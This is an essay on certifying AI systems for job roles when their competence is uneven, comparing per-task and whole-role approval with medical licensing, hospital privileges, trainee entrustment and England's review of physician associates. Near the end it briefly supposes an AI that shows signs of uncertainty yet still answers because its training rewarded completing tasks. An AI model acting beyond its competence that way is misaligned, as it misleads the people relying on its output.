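# Certifying AI systems for a role when their competence is uneven

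## Uneven competence and what a certificate promises

Certifying an AI system for a role means using recorded evidence to decide which parts of a job the system may do and under what conditions. General-purpose AI models now do most tasks in many office and professional jobs well, but still fail on a few that look no harder. An employer who gets good answers from a model on twenty ordinary cases may find that the next case is of a kind the model always gets wrong.

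Here, a role is a whole job, such as a pharmacist's or a claims handler's, including all its cases and tasks. A task is a part of a role defined closely enough to test separately, such as checking a new prescription against the patient's other medicines. A certificate is a recorded decision that a particular system may do particular work under stated conditions, together with the evidence for that decision. A memo in a company's files can count as one.

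Under per-task certification, the certifier approves the system for each task separately, and people do the tasks it isn't approved for. Under whole-role certification, the certifier approves the system for every task in the role based on one overall assessment. Human licensing is closer to whole-role certification, though the law limits what each class of licensee may do.

The certifier may be the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work. Deployers know their own cases best but have the strongest reason to want the system certified. An independent body, such as a testing laboratory or a professional association, has less stake in the result but must usually get realistic cases from the deployer. A regulator can make certification compulsory but rarely sees the daily work of any one office.

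The research group Epoch AI is a small example of a deployer approving AI for one task but not for a whole role, although it did not call this certification. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded six leading models on the group's own work, by the standards it applies to employees. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Handing over a task would have required 100%, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work from these two models if an employee had submitted it. But the group had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This loose standard presumably suffices because somebody looks at the chart before it goes out.

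### The jagged frontier

An AI system has uneven competence when it performs well on most tasks in a domain but fails on others that people would judge equally easy. Many writers call this jaggedness, after "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier", an experimental study that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues circulated in September 2023 and published in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

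The researchers measured the baseline performance of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write instructions for it. One task involved inventing a product and bringing it to market, which required ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The other was a brand-strategy case whose right answer depended on reconciling a spreadsheet with hints buried in interview notes.

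On the product assignment, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On the brand case, they did worse than those without AI. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that 84.5% of the consultants without AI answered correctly, against 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the overview. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the main point of the interviews, and the consultants tended to follow it to the wrong conclusion. The "frontier" is the line between tasks the AI can do and tasks it cannot. It is jagged because two tasks that seem about equally difficult to a person may lie on opposite sides of it, with no obvious sign of which is which.

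The experiment measured people working with a model, not the model alone, which if anything makes the result more worrying for a certifier. Experienced professionals did a task worse with the AI than their colleagues did without it, which casts doubt on the obvious safeguard of leaving hard cases to human judgement. But we cannot tell from a single brand-strategy case how much of a consultant's work lay beyond the frontier, even in 2023.

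Ethan Mollick, one of the experimenters, has since tried Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4, on a range of projects. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he concluded that jaggedness remains but "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The gaps he found were in taste and judgement. When he asked for a website recreating a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the model offered confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. Each repair took minutes, but Mollick had to point out every problem himself. In the consultants' field, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports average scores on 29 kinds of work activity, ranging from 70.9% for identifying business opportunities to near-perfect marks for well-bounded explanation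 and mathematical analysis.

Mollick's remark about simple errors goes a little too far. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, consists of 544 questions that people can solve in about a minute, such as counting objects in a picture or following a formatting rule. It includes only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so its failure rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. Individual people scored 90.8% on the quarter of the questions that human testers attempted.

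The best model makes fewer mistakes than a person, even on questions chosen to be hard for models, but it makes them on different kinds of question. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated, at −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people find easy. A certifier who tests what an employee would find hard will therefore test the wrong things.

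### Constant, patterned and random failure

If a system fails 5% of the time in some role, the right remedy depends on where those failures occur. The system may fail at one task every time (constant failure), its failures may cluster in cases that share some feature (patterned failure), or they may occur anywhere (random failure).

Constant failure means that the system always fails a task. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports what may be an example. It covers 17 visual tasks, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, scored zero on 11 of them, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. Each task had only five questions, too few to show whether the model always fails or only usually fails. The remedy is to leave the task to people until a better model is available. Constant failure is the easiest kind for a certifier to handle,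 because even a few test cases will expose it.

A system's failures are patterned when it does a task well except on some recognisable cases. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated questions from templates by filling in different values, such as a person's name, and found that failures were concentrated in a small subset of the values. The patterns in *Humanity's First Exam* are easier to describe. Partly hidden or overlapping objects were a factor in 16% of the failed model-question pairs. In 8% of wrong responses, the model answered the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one given, or accepted a false premise.

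Such failures are worth looking for because they share a cause, so one fix resolves many errors. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing software, recommends working on them first for that reason. Where no fix is available, the deployer can try to detect the problem cases and pass them to a person, which is called escalation.

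A certifier can see a good average score from a system that tends to fail on cases with a particular feature. If that feature occurs in one case in fifty, a test of a hundred cases will contain about two such cases, and the system can fail both and still score 98%. The score also won't hold in an office where the feature is common, because the same system will fail much more often there.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a further reason to distrust averages. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, where the planks between them sag more when the gaps are longer. Suppose spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the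 distance is still on the longer ones. On this account, better models fail less but their competence stays just as uneven.

The result depends on users' cases being spread evenly across the range of possible tasks. Real cases aren't, and common ones may well fall where a model's training was densest. A second result in the same work matters more for certification. Users who can see where a model is reliable can benefit from it even when it would be foolish to use it without that knowledge. This is the economic argument for per-task certification, because a list of approved tasks shows users roughly where the model is reliable.

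A system fails randomly when it sometimes gets a case right and sometimes wrong, and nothing about the case signals which will happen. The deployer therefore has no category of cases to escalate. It can run the system several times and compare the answers, check every output by another method, or accept the failures if they are rare and do little enough harm. For the certifier, one success on a case is weak evidence that the system will succeed on the next attempt. Small differences between systems also grow when a system must succeed every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try. The gap widened to 29.4 points when a model had to be right on all sixteen attempts, four at each of four near-identical questions.

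Real failures are not always so easy to sort. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on that sixteen-attempt measure came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions that it failed on only some runs. Most of the questions that a model always fails do not indicate a missing skill. Among the top 12 models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its near-twins, and in 61% to 85% of the groups of four with any failure, exactly one question accounted for it. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused hardly any failures.

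A failure of this sort is repeatable, but nobody can say in advance which cases will cause it. Running the system again does not correct the error, and in a case like that spatial puzzle a second model would probably be wrong too. A certifier can at least identify the kind of failure by rerunning each failed case, both unchanged and with small changes. If the failure vanishes when the unchanged case is rerun, it was random. If it persists and the altered versions also fail, there is probably a pattern to look for. If it persists but the altered versions succeed, the certifier should treat the task as one with scattered failures and count them.

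### The terms of the promise

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that uneven capabilities are difficult to assess with a single metric, and later tests by Epoch AI support this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index of general capability.

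With a useful certificate, the certifier promises only that a named configuration of the system will fail at no more than a stated rate on a named range of cases, with separate limits for failures of different severity. In an invented example, the certifier might promise that, for written requests from existing customers, this version of the system, with these instructions and settings, will mishandle at most 1 in 200 changes of address and will send a customer's papers to a stranger in at most 1 in 100,000.

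The failure rate has to be stated as an upper bound that the evidence supports, because a system may fail rarely in a test by luck. It also has to distinguish failures by severity, because disclosing a medical record is worse than writing a clumsy letter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that every safety-critical field ties reliability to consequences in this way. It also treats consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions and the ability to recognise likely failure as separate things to measure, since a more capable system is not necessarily more reliable.

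Aviation has the best-known version. *AC 25.1309 1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, grades aircraft system failures from minor to catastrophic. According to an encyclopedia article on the guidance, *AC 25.1309-1*, a major failure condition must have an average probability below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and a catastrophic one below 1 in a billion. Conditions with no effect on safety have no limit. The guidance also requires that no single failure be enough to cause a catastrophe. That requirement probably carries over to AI better than the numerical limits do, because a deployer can put a second check behind a dangerous step long before anyone can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion.

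The certified configuration is the exact system that the certifier tested: model version, instructions, tools, settings and checks. Changing even one setting can greatly affect performance. *Humanity's First Exam* reports that when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was set to reason less before answering, its sixteen-attempt score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3.1 points on visual perception questions. A deployer that chose the lower setting to save money would be running a different system for certification purposes, and a quick trial on pictures would show little of the drop.

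A certificate needs to name the range of cases it covers because an AI system's failures follow patterns. A bound on the failure rate holds for cases like those in the test, mixed in roughly the same proportions. If the system often gets a certain kind of case wrong, either the bound has to allow for those cases or something has to keep them from reaching the system.

### An invented role with ten tasks

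An invented role with ten tasks illustrates the choice between the two kinds of certification. Nine of the tasks make up 96% of the cases, and the AI system fails 0.5% of the time on each. The tenth makes up the remaining 4%, and the system fails 20% of the time on it. To an experienced person in the job, the tenth task looks no harder than the others. Whether the system passes depends on the rule for combining the ten results.

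## How professions limit what a licensed person may do

An employer hiring a person for that ten-task role would rarely test all ten tasks. The employer would check the candidate's qualification, ask some questions, perhaps supervise them for a few months, and trust that they could do the rest. Medicine is a useful case for studying when such trust is justified, because mistakes can kill and several occupations with very different training compete for the same work. A doctor in an American hospital works under several permissions at once, from a licence that covers all of medicine to the hospital's approval for a single procedure.

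The medical licence is the broadest permission a doctor holds. Virginia's legal definition of medical practice, which McMenamin (2025) quotes in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, covers preventing, diagnosing and treating any physical or mental ailment "by any means or method". A doctor earns the licence by finishing medical school, passing national examinations and completing some supervised training. It is close to pure whole-role certification, since the licence itself allows a dermatologist to perform brain surgery.

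Scope-of-practice laws restrict other clinicians more tightly. They fix which services each class of licensed professionals may provide, and under what supervision. The two classes whose work overlaps most with that of doctors are nurse practitioners, who are nurses with a graduate degree, and physician assistants, who have a shorter medical training and work alongside a doctor. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) puts a physician's training at four years of university, four of medical school and three to seven of residency. A nurse practitioner needs a four-year nursing degree and one to four years of graduate study, with no compulsory residency. As of 2021, about half the US states still required a physician to supervise nurse practitioners. A nurse practitioner who moves to another state can therefore gain or lose the right to treat patients alone with no change in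 competence, which suggests that these laws reflect lobbying as well as evidence about competence.

Specialty certification covers one field of medicine, such as cardiology. A specialty board awards it to doctors who have trained in the field and passed the board's examination. The law doesn't generally require it, but many hospitals do.

Hospital privileges are the narrowest permission, and the closest thing medicine has to per-task certification. A privilege lets one named clinician do one kind of work in one hospital. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, explained the rules to state inspectors in *Requirements for Hospital Medical Staff Privileging* (2004). A clinician's ability to perform each listed task "must be assessed and not assumed", and neither a licence nor board certification is enough by itself. The medical staff review the clinician's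 training, recent work and patient outcomes, remove any task the clinician can't do competently, and repeat the appraisal at least every 24 months. The governing body makes the final decision, but it may not grant a privilege for a procedure the hospital doesn't perform, however skilled the applicant.

A hospital's narrower check makes a doctor's broad licence more acceptable. But doctors don't need a hospital's permission to see patients in a private office, so the public relies much more on the licence and the doctor's own restraint there.

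### From long lists to core bundles

Hospitals have tried two ways of granting privileges. The older one, which administrators call the laundry list, dates from the 1950s, when the American College of Surgeons recommended it. According to the Credentialing Resource Center's *What's wrong with laundry list privileging?*, many doctors then were general practitioners or had learned on the job after medical school. Hospitals could tell little from a doctor's title about what the doctor could do, so it made sense to ask about each procedure.

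Applicants ticked the procedures they wanted on a form. Olivia Loeffler, who directs medical staff services at the HonorHealth hospital network, recalls in *From laundry lists to core privileges* that some forms listed hundreds, including procedures from other specialties. This method was often less rigorous than it looks, because with so many items, hospitals frequently set no minimum training or experience for each one, and reviewers had no consistent standard to apply. Vicki Searcy, a consultant quoted in *Establishing criteria for privileging practitioners*, called writing criteria for every item "an overwhelming task". The lists also fell behind as new procedures appeared. Because no list was complete, a hospital could face an awkward legal question when a doctor did something that wasn't on it.

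Many hospitals have therefore moved to core privileges, which bundle the activities that anyone properly trained and currently practising in a specialty should be able to perform. Applicants qualify for the whole bundle by meeting one set of criteria. UCLA Health, for example, includes in the core what it believes a majority of applicants can do. A general surgeon's core might include removing an appendix, while robotic surgery would require separate evidence of training and experience.

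On paper, the bundle doesn't relax the per-task rule. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, says in its guidance *Privileging Process* that a hospital may use bundles only if it defines what is in them, evaluates the applicant's competence in each activity and removes whatever the applicant can't do. A busy committee probably doesn't gather separate evidence on every item, though. It more likely looks at the applicant's residency, caseload, references and results, and infers that someone who does most of the bundle well can do the rest.

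That inference is probably reasonable for surgeons, since hospitals have watched thousands of people come out of similar residencies. But the people who recommend bundles mostly run or sell privileging systems, and they argue from cost, consistency and legal risk without showing that patients fare better. The inference is much weaker for an AI system, because a new model has no large cohort of similarly trained predecessors and its competence is likely to be uneven. Like hospitals in the 1950s, a certifier of AI has a candidate whose title reveals little. The certifier also faces the laundry list's main problem, which is that a list of three hundred approved tasks is of little use if nobody has set a standard for each.

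### Entrusting trainees with one activity at a time

Privileges are mostly for clinicians who have finished their training. For trainees, Olle ten Cate, a medical education researcher in Utrecht, developed the entrustable professional activity, a unit of professional work, such as taking over a ward's patients from the previous shift, that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee is good enough at it. *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities*, a guide by ten Cate and colleagues, argues that it is better to assess these units than separate competencies, because each unit requires several competencies at once. A supervisor can't tell from a high mark for communication whether a trainee will notice the one patient on the ward who is getting worse.

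The supervisor's decision concerns how much independence to allow, as well as whether to allow the activity at all. ten Cate distinguishes five levels:

1. The trainee may watch but not perform the activity.
2. The trainee may perform it with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee may perform it with a supervisor elsewhere but quickly available.
4. The trainee may perform it unsupervised.
5. The trainee may supervise others who perform it.

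A trainee can be at level 4 for one activity and level 2 for another. In his lecture slides, ten Cate plots one trainee's competence in several activities as separate curves, which reach the threshold for unsupervised work at different times. He also marks a loss of trust, to show that a supervisor can withdraw independence as well as grant it. For the most important decisions, *Entrustment as Assessment* recommends combining several kinds of evidence, such as short observations at work, feedback from a range of colleagues and tests of knowledge and skill.

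Entrustment certifies a trainee for each task at a stated level of supervision, which fits uneven competence better than a licence does. Medical law still lags behind this practice. *Entrustment as Assessment* urges doctors to persuade regulators, insurers and patients that a trainee can be ready to bear full responsibility for specific tasks before qualifying for the whole role. In *How can Entrustable Professional Activities serve the quality of health care provision*, ten Cate (2022) discusses using these activities in licensing and certification.

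A deployer could use the five levels almost unchanged, though few would want an AI system at level 5 soon. The basis for a supervisor's trust would be harder to reproduce. Supervisors watch the same trainee for months and see what the trainee does when unsure. Level 3 depends on that knowledge, because a supervisor down the corridor can help only if the trainee knows when to call.

### The Leng Review and the undiagnosed patient

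England recently had to decide what members of a whole occupation may do. Physician associates, the British counterpart of physician assistants, have worked in the National Health Service since 2002, and by 2025 there were more than 3,500 full-time equivalents. Some employers had used them to fill gaps in doctors' rotas without allowing for the associates' shorter training. After several deaths and a bitter public argument, the government asked Professor Gillian Leng to find out whether the role was safe and effective.

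*The Leng review* (2025) could not determine from patients' outcomes whether associates were safe. Research in general practice showed no difference in outcomes but was too limited to make a compelling case either way, and hospital studies were small and inconclusive. Associates appeared more often than expected in coroners' warnings, but less often than expected in hospital records of "never events", which are serious errors that should not occur. Doctors also told the review that supervisors regularly caught potential safety incidents before they caused harm. If so, a good record under supervision is weak evidence of how safe associates would be without it, and the same will be true of an AI system whose work somebody checks.

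Leng therefore drew the line at diagnosing and choosing the first treatment for patients with new symptoms, which almost all of people's safety concerns were about. At that point the risk of missing an unusual disease is greatest, the breadth of a doctor's training matters most, and an initial mistake can be catastrophic. Her fourth recommendation was that associates should not see "undifferentiated" patients, those nobody has clinically assessed yet, except within clearly defined national protocols. The exception she had in mind was for adults triaged as having minor ailments.

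She was content, however, for trained associates to keep performing lumbar punctures, which involve putting a needle into the patient's lower spine. So she draws the line mainly by whether someone has already worked out what kind of case it is, not by how technical or invasive the task looks. That seems a good principle for AI too, since a system may be excellent at a well-defined task but unsuited to deciding which task a case calls for.

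Leng recommended national job descriptions for new physician associates, and formal credentials for those who later took on more. She did not propose a fixed national scope of practice for them. Critics had told her that it would be unworkable and unenforceable, and that other health professions did not have one. But she kept the interim scope that the Royal College of Anaesthetists had written for anaesthesia associates. They do a narrow range of work in operating theatres, with set models of supervision and routine audits of results, which made an explicit list of permitted work easier to keep.

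The government accepted all 18 recommendations, according to the Clinical Services Journal's *Government accepts PA review recommendations*, and renamed physician associates "physician assistants". In October 2026 Leng drafted a protocol for the exception on undifferentiated patients. It would let assistants see these patients if they worked in a consultant-led team and a doctor made the final diagnosis. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, called the proposal dangerous, as Pye (2026) reported in *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients*.

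The most telling objection came from the Doctors' Association UK, a campaign group, which pointed out that nobody can know at triage which apparently minor complaint conceals a serious disease (DAUK, 2026). Doctors have an interest in keeping this work, but the point is sound, because a rule that reserves dangerous cases for doctors fails if those cases look like the others on arrival. Under the draft, a doctor makes the final diagnosis. That will help if the doctor looks closely enough to notice what the assistant missed, but one supervisor could oversee up to three assistants.

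Some specialties have set stricter limits. Waters (2026) reported in *PAs' work in radiology defined in draft guidance by college* that the Royal College of Radiologists would bar assistants from assessing new symptoms, prescribing, and planning or delivering radiotherapy, and that it saw no role for them in diagnostic radiology. On 4 December, while the government's consultation on Leng's draft was still open, Pye (2026) reported in *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA* that officials had refused to name the 84 organisations they had approached.

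### Nurse practitioners in veterans' emergency departments

Better evidence on outcomes comes from the United States. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, allowed its nurse practitioners to work without physician supervision, even in states that required it. Chan and Chen used the change to compare nurse practitioners with physicians across 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020.

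Departments had been sending healthier patients to the nurse practitioners, which makes their results look better in a simple comparison. Their patients went home sooner, cost less and had fewer preventable hospitalisations in the next 30 days (0.8% against 1.4%). To correct for this, Chan and Chen used the staff schedule. On days with more nurse practitioners on duty, an arriving patient was more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to the patient's health. They compared days with more and fewer nurse practitioners on duty, within the same department and at similar times of the year and week, to estimate what difference the type of clinician made.

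The result reversed, with nurse practitioners on average lengthening a patient's stay by 11%, or 18 minutes, and raising the cost of the visit by 7%, or $66. They also raised preventable hospitalisations by 0.25 percentage points, or 20% of the average rate. Chan and Chen found no statistically significant effect on deaths, though their estimate doesn't rule out a small increase or decrease. A simple comparison of an AI system with a deployer's staff can easily mislead too, because the AI will usually get the easier cases first.

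A scope limit that gave nurse practitioners only the simpler cases would save money, but it would not clearly remove the avoidable harm to patients. Nurse practitioners raised the cost of a visit by 25% for the most severe 5% of cases, but by only 7% for patients in the second-lowest quarter by number of other illnesses. However, they raised preventable hospitalisations among the less complex patients, had no significant effect in the most complex quarter, and lowered the rate by three percentage points among the most severe cases. They had also admitted many more of those severe patients to hospital straight away. They seem to have been cautious when a case looked serious, so that the avoidable harm fell on patients who looked fairly well.

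Productivity differed more between individual clinicians than between the two professions. In up to 38% of random pairings of a nurse practitioner with a physician, the nurse practitioner is the more productive. Within either profession, a clinician at the 25th percentile of productivity generates about $900,000 more in medical spending a year than one at the 75th, roughly three times the average gap between the professions. This is a strong argument for assessing individuals, as hospital privileges are supposed to do. By contrast, every copy of a certified AI configuration is the same system, so a certifier needs to test only one, but any weakness the certifier misses will be in all of them.

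Both sides of the scope debate have responded to the study. The American Medical Association, which represents physicians, promoted it in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED* after it appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2026. *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* reports that the president of the Emergency Nurses Association objected to the methods of the 2022 first version and said that it minimised nurses' contribution. The method looks careful, but the result covers emergency departments, where cases are harder than in most places nurse practitioners work.

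The case for wider scope rests mainly on evidence from primary care. Laurant and colleagues' 2005 systematic review of trials there found comparable outcomes for nurses and doctors. Chan and Chen point out that the reviewers urged caution, because only one study was large enough to establish equivalence and most followed patients for a year or less. Currie and Zhang (2025) used far more data and found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants together may do no worse than physicians in veterans' primary care. But nearly all of their data came from years when physicians had to supervise, so the finding is weak evidence for removing supervision.

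Advocates of wider scope also argue that where doctors are scarce, the alternative to a nurse practitioner may be a long wait or no appointment. Comparing clinicians who treat the same patient doesn't account for this. Some studies of states that loosened their laws found that patients used more care, and one found better access and outcomes in mental health, while another found little effect on access or prices. An AI system that does somewhat worse than a good employee could likewise be worth approving if the work would otherwise go undone.

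### What a short examination takes for granted

A medical licensing examination samples a tiny part of medicine, and AI systems have already passed the American ones. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, describes a proposal to license medical AI in much the same stages as a clinician. Whether an examination can support a broad licence depends on what else is true of the candidate. A human doctor also has years of supervised practice, and the examination relies on three assumptions that examiners seldom need to state.

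Human skills tend to go together. A candidate who reads ten heart tracings correctly can probably read the eleventh, and candidates who do well in one branch of medicine tend to do well in others. A common curriculum strengthens this tendency. The same may not be true of an AI system, given how differently people and models scored in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Examiners also assume common sense. They don't check whether a candidate would notice that the notes on the desk belong to another patient, or that an adult can't weigh seven kilograms. Nearly every candidate would notice, and supervisors should have caught those who wouldn't before the examination. An AI system hasn't come through the same training and supervision, so it might identify a rare disease from the notes without checking that they belong to the right patient.

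The most important assumption is that professionals know their limits and respect them. The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers British doctors and, since December 2024, physician assistants, makes this a duty in *Good medical practice*: "You must recognise and work within the limits of your competence." They must also work under supervision that suits the task, consult colleagues where appropriate and refer patients to someone else when that serves the patients better. The GMC's *Leadership and management* adds that they must be willing to ask for help. A doctor's licence is broad, but the duty narrows it to the work each doctor judges himself or herself competent to do, which is why dermatologists don't perform brain surgery.

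People don't always meet this duty. In Leng's survey, physician associates were much more likely than doctors to think that particular tasks were suitable for associates. Still, the nurse practitioners in veterans' hospitals asked for help without being required to. For comparable patients, they used formal consultations 11% more than physicians did, and they also ordered more scans and X-rays.

An AI system could fail at either half of the duty. It may not detect that a case is beyond its competence, or it may show signs of uncertainty and still produce an answer because its training rewarded completing tasks. A regulator also can't deter it by threatening its livelihood. Until a certifier has measured how well a system detects cases beyond its competence, people have to set its limits for it, and to do that they first have to list the role's tasks.

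## Dividing a role into tasks that can be tested

To certify an AI system for a role, somebody has to list the work, group the cases into tasks, write a specification for each task and estimate its task share, the fraction of the role's real cases that belong to it. A job description won't supply the list. An insurer might advertise for someone to handle household claims from first contact to settlement, but whoever gets the job will spend the week on photographs of wet ceilings, disputed valuations, illegible receipts and the occasional fraud.

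### From an inventory to a specification

A common starting point is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which breaks each occupation into short task statements and rates each task's importance and frequency. It helps catch duties that people forget to mention, but its statements contain too little detail to be a basis for certification. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored all 19,265 statements by how far the work consists of producing something rather than judging whether something is correct. When four people independently scored a random sample of 200, they disagreed so widely that Gan concluded no single correct score exists for a task. If people can't agree on whether a statement describes doing work or checking it, they are unlikely to agree on whether an AI system can do that work.

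O*NET also fits some work badly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found it less suited to freelance projects than to long-term occupations, and instead used the categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. For research at AI companies, Epoch AI wrote its own inventory of more than sixty tasks, drawing on published literature and brainstorming, and asked readers to report anything missing. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to choose test domains by O*NET, because AI matters far more in some fields than in others. That objection is fair for people who track the most capable models, but a certifier also needs to know whether a system does the dull tasks in a role correctly.

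Whichever inventory the certifier uses, they then have to find out what people do in this particular office. Logs of emails, tickets and case files show what work arrives, including cases nobody would have thought to list. They leave out whatever nobody writes down, such as a call to a colleague who remembers the customer. Interviews can recover some of that if the interviewer asks about particular recent cases. A claims handler who has to explain what she did about Tuesday's burst pipe, and where she stopped to check something, will mention steps she would leave out of a general account of the job.

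Cases belong in the same task if the system receives the same kind of input, a mistake would do similar harm, and the system is likely to fail for similar reasons. The subject of the case is a weaker guide. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI study that tested models on professional work, found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, while GPT-5 did best on plain text. GPT-5 also left black squares in more than half of the PDFs it produced. If a certifier grouped cases by subject, that fault would be spread across every task that produces a PDF. For the insurer, a burst-pipe claim submitted on a typed form probably belongs in a different task from one submitted as six phone photographs.

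The specification for each task then states what the system will receive, which cases it must not handle, what counts as success and how bad each kind of error would be. To rate severity, a certifier could borrow the scale that Patwardhan and colleagues gave to experts reviewing GPT-5's work that had lost to a human's. The experts could rate each piece as acceptable but weaker than the human's, bad and unfit for use, or catastrophic, as when a model insults a customer or gives the wrong diagnosis. The scale needs adapting to the role. For example, an insurer would probably count sending a settlement letter to the wrong household as catastrophic, even if the letter was well written.

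To estimate task shares, two people can independently sort a random sample of recent cases, perhaps 500, into the draft tasks. A task that receives 20 of them has a share of about 4%. Sorting can also show that the list needs revision. If the sorters keep disagreeing about the same sort of case, the boundary between those tasks is poorly defined, and if many cases fit none of the tasks, one is missing. O*NET's frequency ratings can't replace this sample because they describe an occupation nationally, and one office's mix may be quite different. Task shares also help the deployer decide which tasks are worth certifying, since testing a rare task can cost more than leaving it with people.

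### A specification for moving a patient into a wheelchair

*CRAB-H*, a draft by Eide and Holt of Wybe Labs (November 2026), shows what a full specification might look like. It proposes certifying healthcare robots task by task and works through one task, moving a patient between a bed and a wheelchair, but reports no tests on a robot. Eide and Holt argue that a general score for the robot is of little use because the same machine may also deliver meals, where a failure is an inconvenience, while a failed transfer can injure someone. Wybe Labs develops governance tools for autonomous systems, so it has a commercial interest in the scheme.

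The profile covers patients who weigh between 40 and 120 kg, fall into mobility classes 1 to 3 for getting from sitting to standing, and can signal consent. It excludes patients who are in an episode of pain, have unstable vital signs or can't consent. The room must have a floor that isn't slippery, a wheelchair within 1.5 metres and a clear radius of at least 1.8 metres. There must be no medical emergency in progress, and a qualified care worker must be present and ready to step in throughout. Transfers by hoist or ceiling lift are covered by a separate profile.

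Within those limits, the robot must reach a minimum level on each of five abilities, rated from 1 to 4. Fall detection requires a 4, and the others require a 3.

| Ability | What the robot must do | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Force control | Respond within 200 milliseconds when the force departs more than 15% from the plan; stop if an unexpected force exceeds 50 newtons | 20 complete transfers |
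| Fall detection | Start supporting the patient within 150 milliseconds of an imbalance more than 8° off the planned path; never complete a transfer after detecting instability | 15 simulated falls or near-falls, none missed |
| Distress detection | Pause within 500 milliseconds of a spoken or unspoken sign of distress; recognise at least 95% of test signals | 30 scenarios, with at least two evaluators |
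| Positioning | Put the patient within 50 mm and 5° of the target | 20 transfers with physical measurement |
| Consent | Obtain explicit consent before starting and at each new phase; stop and call a person if the signal is missing or unclear | 25 interactions |

Eide and Holt treat the patient's dignity differently. In their illustration, two evaluators score how well a robot preserves it, but they agree too little for the score to be reliable. Their weighted kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, is 0.58, with a margin of error that extends down to 0.41. The draft requires at least 0.80 even at the low end. The robot's certificate therefore doesn't cover dignity, which becomes a condition of use instead. The operator must write down its policies, have a person watch over dignity in every transfer, and give people a way to report concerns. This is probably the most useful idea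 in the draft, because a certifier who can't measure something reliably may otherwise be tempted to score it anyway or ignore it.

The numbers are less reliable than their precision suggests. Eide and Holt cite two published datasets on the work of carers and therapists as illustrations, but they processed no raw data from either. They also don't explain why the limit on imbalance is 8° and not 5°. The profile allows fewer than one unnecessary stop per 100 transfers but requires only 20 test transfers, too few to establish that rate. By their own calculation, even 20 transfers without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. The draft introduces the dignity scores as hypothetical and later calls them pilot results. It also gives no task share, which a buyer would want to know first, because the consent rule alone might exclude a large part of the transfers in a nursing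 home where many residents have dementia.

### How finely to divide

In the ten-task role invented earlier, the weak task was a separate item. Suppose the certifier had instead combined it with neighbouring tasks that make up 36% of the cases. The system fails 20% of the time on the weak 4% and 0.5% of the time on the rest, so the combined task would show a failure rate of about 2.5%. The combined task might pass despite the weak part. If it failed, the deployer would also lose the use of the system on the 36% of cases it handles well.

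Dividing a role more finely also has drawbacks. Each task needs its own test cases, so a list of 100 tasks needs roughly ten times as many as a list of ten. Each new boundary also creates another chance to assign a case to the wrong task. Typed claims are easy to tell from handwritten ones, but telling simple claims from complicated ones can take as much skill as settling them. The same problem arose with England's undifferentiated patients.

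A certifier should split a task only if the two parts would get different decisions, such as approval for one and human review for the other, and a person or a piece of software can tell them apart before the work begins. If nobody can, the parts have to stay together, and the approval is only as reliable as the estimate of how common the weaker part is. The certifier should probably start with a coarse list of tasks, run a first test, and split tasks where the failures cluster. It then needs to test the new tasks on fresh cases, because a boundary drawn around failures from the first test will make the remainder look better than it is.

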